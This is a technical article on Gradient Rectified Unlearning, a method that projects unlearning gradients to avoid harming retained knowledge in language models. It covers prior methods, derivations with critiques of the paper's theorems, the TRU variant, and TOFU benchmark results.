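# Gradient Rectified Unlearning (GRU) for large language models

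## Unlearning and gradient projection before GRU

Gradient Rectified Unlearning (GRU) is a method for removing chosen knowledge from a large language model while limiting damage to its other abilities. In *GRU*, Yue Wang, Qizhou Wang and colleagues (2025) built it from two older lines of work: a family of loss functions that make a model worse at selected text, and gradient projection, a continual-learning technique that alters a training step when the step would harm something worth keeping.

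Language models memorise parts of their training text, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual reasons for removing some of it. A model can reveal personal details such as social security numbers, or reproduce passages from copyrighted books, the usual example being the Harry Potter novels. A model that assists biologists might also help someone overcome a bottleneck in making a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues also read the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act as requiring applications to delete, on request, information contained in training samples.

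The ideal remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the forget set, the data whose influence must be removed. A model that was never trained on this data cannot carry traces of it. But language models have billions of parameters and learn from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (Belieni, Erthal and colleagues, 2026) still describes retraining at this scale as prohibitively expensive. Deletion requests also keep arriving during a model's life, so a provider would have to retrain repeatedly.

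Unlearning methods start from the finished model and fine-tune it briefly. Some researchers aim to imitate a model retrained without the targeted data. Others, including Qizhou Wang, Jin Peng Zhou and colleagues in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025), try to erase the targeted knowledge as fully as possible, whether or not the result matches a retrained model. In both cases the model should keep its performance on everything else, which most methods represent with a retain set, a sample of data to be kept.

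### When one training step undoes another

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on some data. Its gradient is a vector with one entry per parameter, pointing in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A training step moves the parameters $\theta$ a short way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step.

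Unlearning involves two gradients. The unlearning gradient $g_u$ comes from the base objective, the loss that drives the forgetting. The retain gradient $g_r$ comes from the retain loss, which is the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set. Their inner product $\langle g_u, g_r\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Dividing it by the lengths of both vectors gives their cosine, which runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between them. For a small step against $g_u$, the retain loss $R$ changes roughly as follows:

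$$R(\theta - \eta\, g_u) \approx R(\theta) - \eta\,\langle g_u, g_r\rangle .$$

If the inner product is negative, the gradients conflict, because the last term adds to the loss and the unlearning step makes the model worse on the data it should keep. Suppose a model had just two parameters, with $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $g_u = (-1, 2)$. The inner product is −1 and the cosine is about −0.45. The unlearning step moves the parameters by $\eta\,(1, -2)$. The first component raises the retain loss by about $\eta$, and the second has no effect on it. This analysis holds only to first order. On a sharply curved loss surface, a long step can raise the retain loss even when the inner product is zero.

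### Losses that make a model forget

The simplest base objective is gradient ascent (GA). Write $p(s;\theta)$ for the probability that the model assigns to a text $s$. GA minimises the average log-probability of the $n$ texts in the forget set $D_u$:

$$L_{GA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s\in D_u} \log p(s;\theta).$$

Ordinary training raises this quantity, so lowering it should roughly reverse the training on those texts. But the loss falls towards minus infinity as the probability approaches zero, so it has no minimum at which the optimiser could stop. Zhang and colleagues found that, in a simple classifier, an example the model already gets wrong still yields a gradient of roughly constant size, which keeps moving the parameters away from where they started.

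They saw the consequences on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Under GA, the model's general usefulness quickly fell to zero and its answers became gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, GA did best at the sixth gradient step and then deteriorated drastically. One could stop early, but the best step to stop at varied from case to case, with no pattern they could discern.

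Gradient difference (GD) tries to hold the model in place by adding the retain loss, computed on $m'$ texts from the retain set $D_r$:

$$L_{GD} = L_{GA} + \lambda R, \qquad R = -\frac{1}{m'}\sum_{s\in D_r}\log p(s;\theta),$$

with the weight $\lambda$ usually set to 1. In practice the GA term tends to dominate. It can fall without limit, whereas the retain loss cannot go below zero and usually starts low, because the model already does well on that data. Choosing a better weight is harder than it sounds. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GDR-GMA*, tried nine ways of dividing the weight between the two gradients in an image classifier. With 0.4 or more on the forgetting gradient, the losses on both sets rose. With 0.3 or less, neither loss moved much. No setting between 0.1 and 0.9 gave forgetting without damage.

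Balancing the forget and retain losses would not remove the conflict between them. *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining* (2025) points out that opposing gradient components may cancel each other, or the retain loss may restore what the forget loss was removing.

Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a replacement for GA, changes the forgetting term itself. They took it from direct preference optimization, an alignment method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and kept only the rejected half:

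$$L_{NPO} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s\in D_u} \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left[1+\left(\frac{p(s;\theta)}{p(s;\theta_{org})}\right)^{\beta}\right].$$

Here $\theta_{org}$ denotes the parameters before unlearning and $\beta$ is a positive constant. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the GA gradient with a weight on each example:

$$w(s) = \frac{2\,p(s;\theta)^{\beta}}{p(s;\theta)^{\beta}+p(s;\theta_{org})^{\beta}}.$$

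The weight starts at 1. With $\beta = 1$, once the probability of a forget example has dropped to a hundredth of its original value, the weight is about 0.02 and the example contributes little to the update. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weighting disappears and NPO reduces to GA. For a logistic regression model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the starting parameters grows linearly with the number of steps under GA but only logarithmically under NPO.

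So NPO slows the damage but does not remove its cause, because the weighting reduces the size of an example's contribution to the step without changing its direction. An example whose gradient conflicts with the retain gradient still conflicts with it, but has less effect on the step.

Qizhou Wang and colleagues quantify this with the G-effect, the inner product of the unlearning gradient and the gradient of the loss on some other data. When the other data is the data to be kept, the G-effect amounts to the conflict test above. They tracked it while the language model Llama-2-7B unlearned 5% of TOFU. GA harmed other data about as much as it affected the forget set, or more. Both effects were much smaller under NPO. The same analysis led them to weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which multiplies each token's log-probability by a power of the token's current probability. A token therefore influences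 the update less as it becomes unlikely, which they say works like early stopping.

Even with such refinements, the effect on retained data stayed negative overall for the objectives they examined, and small harms add up over many steps. But they noted that a step can in principle serve both goals, as long as the loss gradients on the two sets do not point in exactly the same direction. In the two-parameter example, dropping the first component of $g_u$ and keeping the second gives such a step.

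### Projection, from continual learning to unlearning

Researchers in continual learning had been making that kind of correction since 2017. In continual learning, a network learns a series of tasks, and each new task tends to wipe out what it learned from earlier ones. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, stored a few examples from every past task and required that no update raise the loss on any past task's examples. They replaced this requirement with the condition that the proposed gradient have a nonnegative inner product with each past task's gradient. If the proposed gradient violates this condition, Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM) substitutes the closest gradient that satisfies it, which it finds by solving a small quadratic program.

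The test assumes that the loss is close to linear over one step and that the stored examples represent the old tasks well. In experiments on 20 tasks of recognising rotated handwritten digits, with one pass over the data, GEM reached an average accuracy of 86%, compared with 53% for a single network without the constraint. However, it had to compute a gradient for every past task at every step.

*Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018) reduces that overhead by merging the constraints into one. A-GEM draws a random batch from the whole memory and computes a single reference gradient on it. When the inner product of the proposed and reference gradients is negative, A-GEM divides it by the squared length of the reference gradient, multiplies the reference gradient by the result, and subtracts that from the proposed gradient. In the example above, with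 $g_r$ as the reference, this turns $(-1, 2)$ into $(0, 2)$. GRU makes the same correction when gradients conflict, though its paper cites GEM and not A-GEM.

However, A-GEM protects old tasks less well than GEM. It constrains only their average loss, rather than the loss on each task, so one task can get worse while others improve. A single gradient computed from a retain set with many kinds of knowledge has the same weakness.

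In multi-task learning, a network trains on several tasks at once, and all have equal standing, with no old task to protect. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) therefore corrects both gradients in a conflicting pair. When two task gradients have a negative cosine, its method, PCGrad, removes from each the part that opposes the other. With more than two tasks, it goes through them in random order.

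Yu and colleagues argued that conflict between gradients is harmful when the gradients also differ greatly in size and the curvature is high, because the optimiser then overestimates the gain on the dominant task and underestimates the loss on the other. Conflict alone is not harmful, in their view, because the plain average of the gradients still points downhill on the combined loss. Unlearning with GA plausibly involves at least conflict and a large difference in gradient size. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) objects that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step. It also takes PCGrad's reliance on random ordering as a sign that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right.

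Projection was first used for unlearning in image classifiers. *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks* (Hoang, Rana and colleagues, 2023) introduced Projected-Gradient Unlearning (PGU), which is stricter than the methods above. For each layer, PGU finds the main directions occupied by the retained data's inputs and subtracts every part of the forgetting gradient that lies in those directions, whether or not it conflicts. It can derive the directions from a stored summary of the full training set, so at unlearning time it needs only the forget set. In one test, PGU removed 500 images of a single class from a classifier in about 88 seconds, while retraining took 1,021 seconds. Its error on the removed images was 9.9%, close to the retrained model's 9.3%.

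Lin and colleagues' method, GDR-GMA, is closer to GRU. It treats forgetting and retaining as two tasks, projects one task's gradient onto the plane perpendicular to the other's when they conflict, and separately adjusts their sizes so that neither dominates. It also addresses the problem that a step that preserves retained images can undo the forgetting of images outside the current batch. Recomputing the gradients of all those images would take too long. Lin and colleagues found that an image's gradient changes little from one epoch (a full pass over the data) to the next, so they store the previous epoch's gradients in a "gradient bank" and reuse them.

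Yue Wang and colleagues name this bank as the main obstacle to using GDR-GMA on language models. One gradient of a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and the bank stores one for each of the other forget examples. GRU keeps a single running average of the retain gradient instead of caching gradients across epochs.

The GRU paper also distinguishes the two methods by how they use the retain gradient. GDR-GMA adds it to the update, which the paper says may cause overfitting to the retain set, while GRU uses it only to constrain the unlearning gradient. (With GD as the base objective, the retain gradient does enter GRU's update, through the loss.) The paper reports no experiment comparing the two methods, so it supports the overfitting claim only by argument.

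PGU and GDR-GMA had shown that projection can help a classifier with a fixed list of classes. A language model has to stay useful across far more subjects than any retain set covers, and unlearning usually runs for only a few epochs on small, noisy batches. In early 2025, it was still unclear whether projection could keep such a model usable during unlearning.

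## The GRU update rule and its guarantees

Wang and colleagues posted GRU as a preprint in March 2025, revised it in June and presented it in July at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Vancouver. They started by tracking the retain loss and the cosine between the unlearning and retain gradients over about 30 steps of ordinary unlearning, while a model forgot 5% of the TOFU authors. Under both GA and NPO, the cosine dropped sharply once unlearning began, and the retain loss rose.

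The angle between the gradients does not alone determine the damage. Wang and colleagues plot the cosine on the same scale for both methods, but their scale for the retain loss runs to 4 for GA and only 0.8 for NPO. This fits the first-order analysis, in which the harm depends on the inner product, and therefore also on the gradients' lengths. A correlation between the cosine and the retain loss also does not prove that one causes the other. The runs with GRU are better evidence, because the researchers intervened on the conflict and both curves stayed roughly stable.

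### The closest harmless step

GRU replaces $g_u$ with a rectified gradient $\tilde g_u$, which is the solution of a small optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\tilde g_u}\ \|\tilde g_u - g_u\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle \tilde g_u, g_r\rangle \ge 0.$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The constraint excludes every step that would, to first order, raise the retain loss, and the minimisation selects the remaining gradient closest to the original.

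To solve the problem, Wang and colleagues attach a multiplier $\kappa \ge 0$ to the constraint and form the Lagrangian

$$\tfrac12\|\tilde g_u - g_u\|^2 - \kappa\,\langle \tilde g_u, g_r\rangle .$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $\tilde g_u$ to zero gives $\tilde g_u = g_u + \kappa g_r$, so the correction is always some multiple of the retain gradient. Substituting this into the constraint gives

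$$\kappa \ge -\frac{\langle g_u, g_r\rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}.$$

The correction has length $\kappa\|g_r\|$, so the smallest permitted $\kappa$ changes the gradient least. If the inner product is already zero or positive, that is $\kappa = 0$. If it is negative, $\kappa$ equals the right-hand side. One formula covers both cases:

$$\tilde g_u = g_u + \frac{\max(-\langle g_u, g_r\rangle,\,0)}{\|g_r\|^2}\; g_r .$$

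This is the formula that Chaudhry and colleagues derived for A-GEM, with $g_r$ in the place of the gradient on stored examples.

For example, if $g_u = (-3, 4)$ and $g_r = (2, 0)$, the inner product is −6, the cosine is −0.6 and $\kappa$ is 6/4 = 1.5. Adding $1.5 \times (2, 0)$ to $g_u$ gives $\tilde g_u = (0, 4)$. At a learning rate of 0.1, the original step would raise the retain loss by about 0.6, while the rectified step leaves it unchanged to first order. The rectified step also slows forgetting, since it lowers the unlearning loss by about 1.6 instead of 2.5.

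If $\phi$ is the angle between two conflicting gradients, rectification multiplies the length of $g_u$ by $\sin\phi$ and the first-order fall in the unlearning loss by $\sin^2\phi$. As the angle approaches 180 degrees, the step shrinks to almost nothing. GRU can therefore unlearn little per step when the base objective strongly opposes retention, which is why Wang and colleagues consider the choice of base objective important.

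The protection also depends on how accurately $g_r$ is estimated. Suppose the true retain gradient in the example were $(2, -1)$, but the retain batch gave $(2, 0)$. The rectified step $(0, 4)$ would still raise the true retain loss by about 0.4, compared with 1.0 without rectification. With the correct gradient, GRU would have produced $(1, 2)$, and the unlearning loss would have fallen by only 0.5. In this case, the bad estimate understates how much forgetting harms retention.

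Rectification can cancel the retain term in base objectives that include the retain loss, such as GD. The GD gradient is the GA gradient plus $\lambda g_r$. If this sum still conflicts with $g_r$, rectification removes its entire component along $g_r$, including the retain term. The step is then the same as the one GRU would take with GA alone, provided both use the same estimate of $g_r$. The retain term changes the step only when it is strong enough to remove the conflict without rectification.

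### The training loop

At each step, GRU does the following:

1. Draw one batch from the forget set and one from the retain set.
2. Compute $g_u$ from the base objective and $g_r$ from the retain loss.
3. Update a running average of the retain gradients, $\bar g_r \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,\bar g_r + \gamma\, g_r$.
4. If $\langle g_u, \bar g_r\rangle$ is negative, apply the formula above with $\bar g_r$ in the place of $g_r$. Otherwise keep $g_u$.
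5. If the result is longer than a threshold $\tau$, scale it down to length $\tau$.
6. Move the parameters against the result.

Step 3 averages gradients over recent steps because a small retain batch gives a noisy gradient. The average approximates the gradient of a larger batch without having to process one. The constant $\gamma$ is the weight of the newest gradient. When $\gamma$ is 0.8, the newest batch contributes 80% of the average, the one before it 16%, and older batches very little. When $\gamma$ is 0.05, a gradient from 20 steps ago still has about a third of the weight of the newest.

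That is a long memory for this kind of training, since forgetting 5% of TOFU (200 questions) takes little more than 30 steps at a batch size of 32 over five epochs. The older gradients in the average were computed at earlier parameters, and the model may have changed considerably since. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that $\gamma$ has to balance noise against this error. They chose 0.8 for MUSE and 0.99 for WMDP, where the average is almost the same as the latest batch gradient.

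The average $\bar g_r$ starts at zero, so its first values are too small in norm. This doesn't affect the projection, which depends only on the direction of $\bar g_r$. However, a step perpendicular to $\bar g_r$ can still conflict with the retain gradient of the current batch or of the whole retain set.

Clipping, in step 5, limits the damage that the linear approximation misses. It shortens the gradient without changing its direction, so a rectified gradient remains perpendicular to $\bar g_r$. In the example, a threshold of 1 would shorten $(0, 4)$ to $(0, 1)$. First-order progress on forgetting would drop to a quarter, while the second-order effects, which grow with the square of the step size, would drop to a sixteenth. This analysis assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, which rescales individual entries of the gradient and can therefore change the step's direction.

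Compared with GA or NPO alone, GRU needs an extra backward pass to compute the gradient on the retain batch. It also has to store $\bar g_r$, a vector with one entry for each trained parameter. The extra computation is smaller relative to methods such as GD, which already process retain data at every step. Wang and colleagues give no running times, so the slowdown is unclear.

### Does the model still forget?

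Wang and colleagues prove one theorem about forgetting and one about retention. The forgetting theorem assumes that the unlearning loss $U$ is bounded below and smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most a constant $K$ times the distance the parameters move. If the learning rate $\eta$ is below $2/K$, GRU is supposed to converge to a local minimum of $U$, unless it reaches a "degenerate" point where $g_u$ and $g_r$ have exactly opposite directions.

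The argument starts from a standard consequence of smoothness:

$$U(\theta - \eta\tilde g_u) \le U(\theta) - \eta\,\langle g_u, \tilde g_u\rangle + \frac{K\eta^2}{2}\|\tilde g_u\|^2 .$$

Since $\tilde g_u$ is what remains of $g_u$ after an orthogonal projection, $\langle g_u, \tilde g_u\rangle$ equals $\|\tilde g_u\|^2$. (The published proof bounds the two terms separately and leaves this equality out, though the conclusion needs it.) The inequality then becomes

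$$U(\theta - \eta\tilde g_u) \le U(\theta) - \eta\left(1 - \frac{K\eta}{2}\right)\|\tilde g_u\|^2 .$$

Each step therefore lowers the unlearning loss as long as $\tilde g_u$ is not zero, so rectification does not turn unlearning into relearning. But this result is weaker than the theorem. Because the loss keeps falling and is bounded below, it must level off, which forces $\tilde g_u$ towards zero. That can happen at a saddle point as well as at a local minimum, or as the two gradients come close to pointing in exactly opposite directions without reaching that point. The proof also uses exact gradients, and a step computed on one small batch can raise the loss on the full forget set.

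The convergence guarantee requires the loss to have a lower bound. NPO's loss has one, but the losses of GA and GD do not. For GA and GD, the argument still shows descent at each step under the smoothness assumption, but it does not establish convergence.

For the degenerate case, Wang and colleagues suggest drawing a new forget batch. This helps if the gradients are opposed only on that batch. But if the gradients on the full forget and retain sets point in opposite directions, every step that lowers the unlearning loss raises the retain loss to first order. GRU removes the harm that a different step could have avoided but not the trade-off itself, although the paper presents its aim as "directly breaking this dichotomy".

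### How much protection does retention get?

The retention theorem compares two single steps from the same parameters, one with GRU and one without. Let $K$ now be the smoothness constant of the retain loss, and let $\ell$ be a lower bound on its curvature along the step. For conflicting gradients, the proof in the paper's appendix amounts to this inequality:

$$R(\theta-\eta g_u) - R(\theta-\eta\tilde g_u) \ \ge\ \eta\,|\langle g_u, g_r\rangle| + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\|g_u\|^2\left(\ell - K\sin^2\phi\right).$$

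The first term is the first-order harm that GRU avoids, and it is always positive. The second term is zero or positive if $\ell \ge K\sin^2\phi$, which is the theorem's main condition. Under this condition, a GRU step leaves the retain loss no higher than the ordinary step would. The theorem also assumes $\eta \le 2/K$, but the proof does not use this assumption.

The condition is easiest to meet in the worst conflicts, because $\sin^2\phi$ is close to 0 when conflicting gradients are nearly opposite and close to 1 when they are nearly perpendicular and barely conflict. Wang and colleagues get this backwards, interpreting $\sin^2\phi$ as the degree of conflict, so that a more severe conflict makes the condition harder to meet. In the earlier example $\sin^2\phi$ is 0.64, so the lowest curvature would have to be at least 64% of the highest. The paper assumes this bound for any gradient, which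 is a strong assumption for a neural network, whose loss surface usually has directions that are nearly flat or curve downwards.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The first term shrinks in proportion to $\eta$ and the second in proportion to $\eta^2$, so if the gradients conflict, a small enough $\eta$ favours GRU whatever the curvature. This argument supports the method better than the curvature condition does.

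The theorem in the March version could never apply when the gradients conflict, which is the only case in which GRU changes anything. It required $\ell$ to be at least $K$ times the ratio $\|g_u - g_r\|^2/\|g_u + g_r\|^2$ and also assumed $\ell \le K$, but that ratio exceeds 1 whenever the inner product of $g_u$ and $g_r$ is negative. Wang and colleagues also read another condition as requiring a learning rate that was not too small. The June revision replaced both requirements.

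Even in its revised form, the theorem concerns a single step. After that step the two models have different parameters, and the result cannot be chained to compare them at the end of training. Nor does it keep the retain loss from rising. With the inner product at zero after rectification, smoothness still permits

$$R(\theta - \eta\tilde g_u) \le R(\theta) + \frac{K\eta^2}{2}\|\tilde g_u\|^2 .$$

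The last term is the second-order residual, which projection does not remove. In the example it is at most $0.08K$ for one step, and 30 steps of the same size could add up to $2.4K$. Clipping limits the residual to $K\eta^2\tau^2/2$ per step. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps would roughly halve the total residual over the same distance, but would take twice as much computation.

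### TRU, a variant without a retain set

GRU protects only the knowledge represented in the retain set, which in TOFU is mainly about other invented authors. Wang and colleagues therefore propose a variant, task vector rectified unlearning (TRU), which needs only the forget set.

A task vector is the change in parameters that results from fine-tuning a model on some data. Adding it to the original parameters $\theta_{org}$ gives the model knowledge of the data, and subtracting it should remove that knowledge. TRU computes a task vector $T_s$ for each forget example $s$, or for each batch if there are many examples. It then rectifies $T_s$ so that subtracting it does not harm the other forget examples, which it uses in place of a retain set. Finally, it scales every vector to length 1 and subtracts their average, multiplied by a strength setting, from the original parameters.

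Wang and colleagues' only argument for protecting examples that the model must also forget is that the other examples can provide information about retention. Plausibly, what the forget examples have in common, such as grammar or answer format, is mostly general ability, and each example's own facts lie in other directions. This reasoning is less convincing when the shared part is what the model must forget, as with a body of hazardous knowledge.

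The printed equations do not match this description. Let $h$ be the gradient of the prediction loss on the other forget examples. Subtracting a rectified vector $\tilde T_s$ changes that loss by about $-\langle \tilde T_s, h\rangle$, so avoiding harm requires $\langle \tilde T_s, h\rangle \ge 0$. The paper has $\langle -\tilde T_s, h\rangle \ge 0$, which requires that the loss on the other examples not fall. With the sign corrected, the derivation of the GRU formula carries over directly:

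$$\tilde T_s = T_s + \frac{\max(-\langle T_s, h\rangle,\,0)}{\|h\|^2}\; h .$$

The paper's solution also multiplies the correction by $T_s$ where this formula has $h$. This error is more serious, because adding a positive multiple of $T_s$ to itself only lengthens the vector, and scaling to length 1 undoes that. With $T_s = (-3, 4)$ and $h = (2, 0)$, the corrected formula gives $(0, 4)$, which scales to $(0, 1)$. The March and June formulas both give $(-0.6, 0.8)$ after scaling, the same as with no rectification. The $T_s$ is probably a misprint, since the paper presents the solution as analogous to GRU's. But if the code followed the printed equation, TRU averaged ordinary task vectors scaled to equal length.

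Wang and colleagues compared TRU with other methods that use no retain data. For Llama-2-7B on TOFU, they report these scores:

| Method | FQ, forgetting 5% | MU, forgetting 5% | FQ, forgetting 10% | MU, forgetting 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −32.13 | 0.63 | −48.59 | 0.63 |
| Retrained model | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Plain task vector | −22.13 | 0.00 | −9.06 | 0.00 |
| GA | −16.93 | 0.00 | −14.37 | 0.00 |
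| WGA | −7.75 | 0.44 | −28.57 | 0.12 |
| NPO | −10.91 | 0.49 | −8.70 | 0.29 |
| TRU | −7.34 | 0.53 | −4.92 | 0.47 |

Of the unlearning methods, TRU has the best forget quality and model utility at both sizes, and the same holds for the smaller model Phi-1.5. At 10%, its utility is much higher than NPO's, but the model still loses about a quarter of its original utility, and its forget quality of −4.92 corresponds to a p-value below 0.01, so TOFU's test still clearly distinguishes it from a retrained model.

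These scores also depend on the strength setting. In the March version, Wang and colleagues varied it for Llama-2-7B at 5%. At a strength of 0.50, forget quality was −9.96 and utility was 0.55. At 0.85, forget quality improved to −0.34, close to the ideal, but utility fell to 0.32. The TRU scores in the table match the run at 0.55, although the paper gives the setting as 0.65. TRU beats NPO on both measures at 0.50 and 0.55. From 0.60 upwards, it forgets more than NPO but keeps less utility.

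It is harder to say how much of this success comes from rectification. Besides rectifying, TRU differs from the plain task vector in giving all vectors the same length and in its tuned strength. Wang and colleagues did not test equal-length vectors without rectification. That comparison would separate these effects and, given the printed formula, matters most.

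## The authors' experiments on TOFU, WMDP and MUSE

Wang and colleagues ran each base objective alone and with GRU on three benchmarks. The model must forget fictional authors in TOFU, hazardous knowledge about biology and hacking in WMDP, and a series of copyrighted books in MUSE. Most of the experiments use TOFU, where GRU also did best.

### How TOFU scores a model

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had GPT-4 invent the 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They then fine-tuned language models on all 4,000 pairs. Because the authors are fictional, a model can only have learned about them from this fine-tuning. This also makes a retrained model easy to produce, since only the fine-tuning has to be repeated, without the forget set. Wang and colleagues used forget sets of 5% and 10% of the authors.

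Forget quality (FQ) starts from the truth ratio, which compares how plausible a model finds wrong and right answers to a question $q$:

$$R_{truth} = \frac{\text{average of } P(\hat a\,|\,q)^{1/|\hat a|} \text{ over five wrong answers } \hat a}{P(\tilde a\,|\,q)^{1/|\tilde a|}} .$$

Here $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the correct answer, and the exponents adjust for length. The ratio is low if the model knows the answer. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the ratios of the unlearned and retrained models over the whole forget set. For $n$ questions, *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives the p-value as roughly $2\exp(-nD^2)$, where $D$ is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

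FQ is the logarithm of this p-value. Wang and colleagues do not state the base, which is 10 in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025), but the spacing of their scores indicates natural logarithms. With 200 questions, $D$ moves in steps of 1/200, so neighbouring scores around −9.5 should differ by about 0.45 with natural logarithms and 0.29 with base 10. Wang and colleagues' scores include −9.04, −9.49 and −9.96, which are 0.45 and 0.47 apart. The usual significance threshold of 0.05, which Maini and colleagues also apply, then corresponds to an FQ of about −3.0. Below that, the difference between the unlearned and retrained models is statistically significant.

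The test penalises differences in both directions. A model can fail because it retains information about the forgotten authors, or because it rates the correct answers as less plausible than a model never trained on them would. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* reports that using the original answers as the reference, instead of paraphrases, can change the result considerably.

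Model utility (MU) is the harmonic mean of nine scores, so a single score near zero pulls MU close to zero. The scores come from applying three measures (the probability of the correct answer, word overlap with it, and a rescaled truth ratio) to three sets of questions, about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts.

### Results on TOFU

The tables below give each score without GRU, then with it. NPO+KL adds a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set, and SimNPO is a version of NPO that does not refer back to the original model. These are the results for Llama-2-7B:

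| Base objective | FQ, 5% | MU, 5% | FQ, 10% | MU, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −32.13 | 0.63 | −48.59 | 0.63 |
| Retrained model | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| GA | −16.93 → −3.52 | 0.00 → 0.52 | −14.37 → −12.19 | 0.00 → 0.31 |
| WGA | −7.75 → −5.10 | 0.44 → 0.57 | −28.57 → −19.79 | 0.12 → 0.51 |
| NPO | −10.91 → −9.96 | 0.49 → 0.54 | −8.70 → −2.51 | 0.29 → 0.46 |
| GD | −13.48 → −12.42 | 0.55 → 0.56 | −13.92 → −11.78 | 0.39 → 0.54 |
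| NPO+KL | −10.43 → −10.43 | 0.51 → 0.56 | −9.43 → −2.11 | 0.31 → 0.45 |
| NPO+GD | −11.91 → −8.17 | 0.53 → 0.57 | −12.61 → −2.94 | 0.48 → 0.50 |
| SimNPO+GD | −9.04 → −9.04 | 0.51 → 0.55 | −9.80 → −9.43 | 0.55 → 0.62 |

And for the smaller Phi-1.5:

| Base objective | FQ, 5% | MU, 5% | FQ, 10% | MU, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −28.85 | 0.52 | −40.52 | 0.52 |
| Retrained model | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
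| GA | −28.06 → −5.10 | 0.00 → 0.36 | −28.57 → −11.37 | 0.00 → 0.25 |
| WGA | −12.42 → −1.95 | 0.03 → 0.44 | −29.86 → −6.69 | 0.01 → 0.42 |
| NPO | −11.91 → −0.93 | 0.36 → 0.39 | −15.76 → −3.16 | 0.33 → 0.37 |
| GD | −6.55 → −5.81 | 0.41 → 0.41 | −50.30 → −13.48 | 0.30 → 0.41 |
| NPO+KL | −11.91 → −0.04 | 0.36 → 0.38 | −17.22 → −3.16 | 0.34 → 0.37 |
| NPO+GD | −12.42 → −9.49 | 0.40 → 0.45 | −19.79 → −7.67 | 0.40 → 0.41 |
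| SimNPO+GD | −12.95 → −12.95 | 0.44 → 0.49 | −26.68 → −25.46 | 0.45 → 0.49 |

Utility rose in all 28 pairs, though only slightly for GD on Phi-1.5 at 5%. Forget quality rose in 25 and stayed the same in three. In the most striking case, GA on Llama-2-7B at 5%, the model was useless without GRU but kept most of its utility with it, and the p-value for forget quality rose from about $4\times10^{-8}$ to 0.03.

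When FQ scores are converted to p-values, six of the 28 GRU results pass the 0.05 threshold: WGA, NPO and NPO+KL on Phi-1.5 at 5%, and NPO, NPO+KL and NPO+GD on Llama-2-7B at 10%. None of the base objectives passes without GRU, but the six models that pass kept only 71% to 85% of the original utility. The model that kept the most utility, SimNPO+GD on Llama-2-7B at 10%, does not pass, with an FQ of −9.43.

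Rectification slows forgetting but can still improve forget quality, probably because some base objectives overshoot. GD on Phi-1.5 at 10% scored −50.30, compared with −40.52 before unlearning, so unlearning moved the model's answers further from those of the retrained model. In such cases, forgetting less can raise the score.

Comparing GA, WGA and NPO with and without GRU also overstates what projection adds, because GRU uses the retain set and these objectives do not. A fairer comparison for GA with GRU is plain GD, against which it has better forget quality but lower utility in all four settings. NPO with GRU has better forget quality than plain NPO+GD in all four settings, often by a wide margin, but slightly lower utility in three. So compared with adding the retain loss, GRU mostly improves forgetting but somewhat reduces utility.

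Adding GRU to objectives that already use retain data gives a cleaner test, and GRU still helps there, but unevenly. It raised GD's utility by less than 0.01 on both models in the 5% setting, but by 0.11 on Phi-1.5 and 0.15 on Llama-2-7B in the 10% setting. Wang and colleagues report one score per setting and no spread over repeated runs, so the smallest differences may be noise.

### Rectification, clipping and tuning

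Since GRU also clips gradients, Wang and colleagues checked whether clipping alone could explain the improvement. On Llama-2-7B at 5%, GA with clipping alone still had a utility of zero, and its forget quality was −20.76, worse than without clipping. For NPO, clipping alone raised utility from 0.492 to 0.497, while GRU raised it to 0.537.

This ablation may have tested only very loose clipping. The paper gives no threshold for the clipping-only runs, but the GRU scores beside them match those from runs with a threshold of 100, the highest in the search. The main results provide better evidence. The GA and NPO runs with GRU on Llama-2-7B at 5% used no clipping, so clipping cannot explain GA's rise from 0.00 to 0.52.

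The moving average of retain gradients looks less useful. When Wang and colleagues switched it off for NPO with GRU, keeping the clipping threshold at 1, utility was 0.566, higher than at any of the 12 averaging settings they list. Forget quality was −9.04, and only two of the 12 settings improved on that. For GA, switching off the average gave almost the same results as giving the newest batch most of the weight, while long averages lowered utility to about 0.45.

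With GD, by contrast, GRU changed the result only when the average gave enough weight to older gradients. When $\gamma$, the weight of the newest gradient, was 0.8 or above, or when there was no average, GRU gave the same result as plain GD. Presumably the retain term already in GD's gradient removed any conflict with the latest retain batch, leaving nothing to rectify.

Wang and colleagues used a grid search on validation data to choose $\gamma$ from 12 values and the clipping threshold $\tau$ from seven, and the chosen settings vary with the model, the base objective and the size of the forget set. They describe no similar search for the base objectives, which ran with fixed learning rates and numbers of epochs, so part of GRU's advantage could come from tuning.

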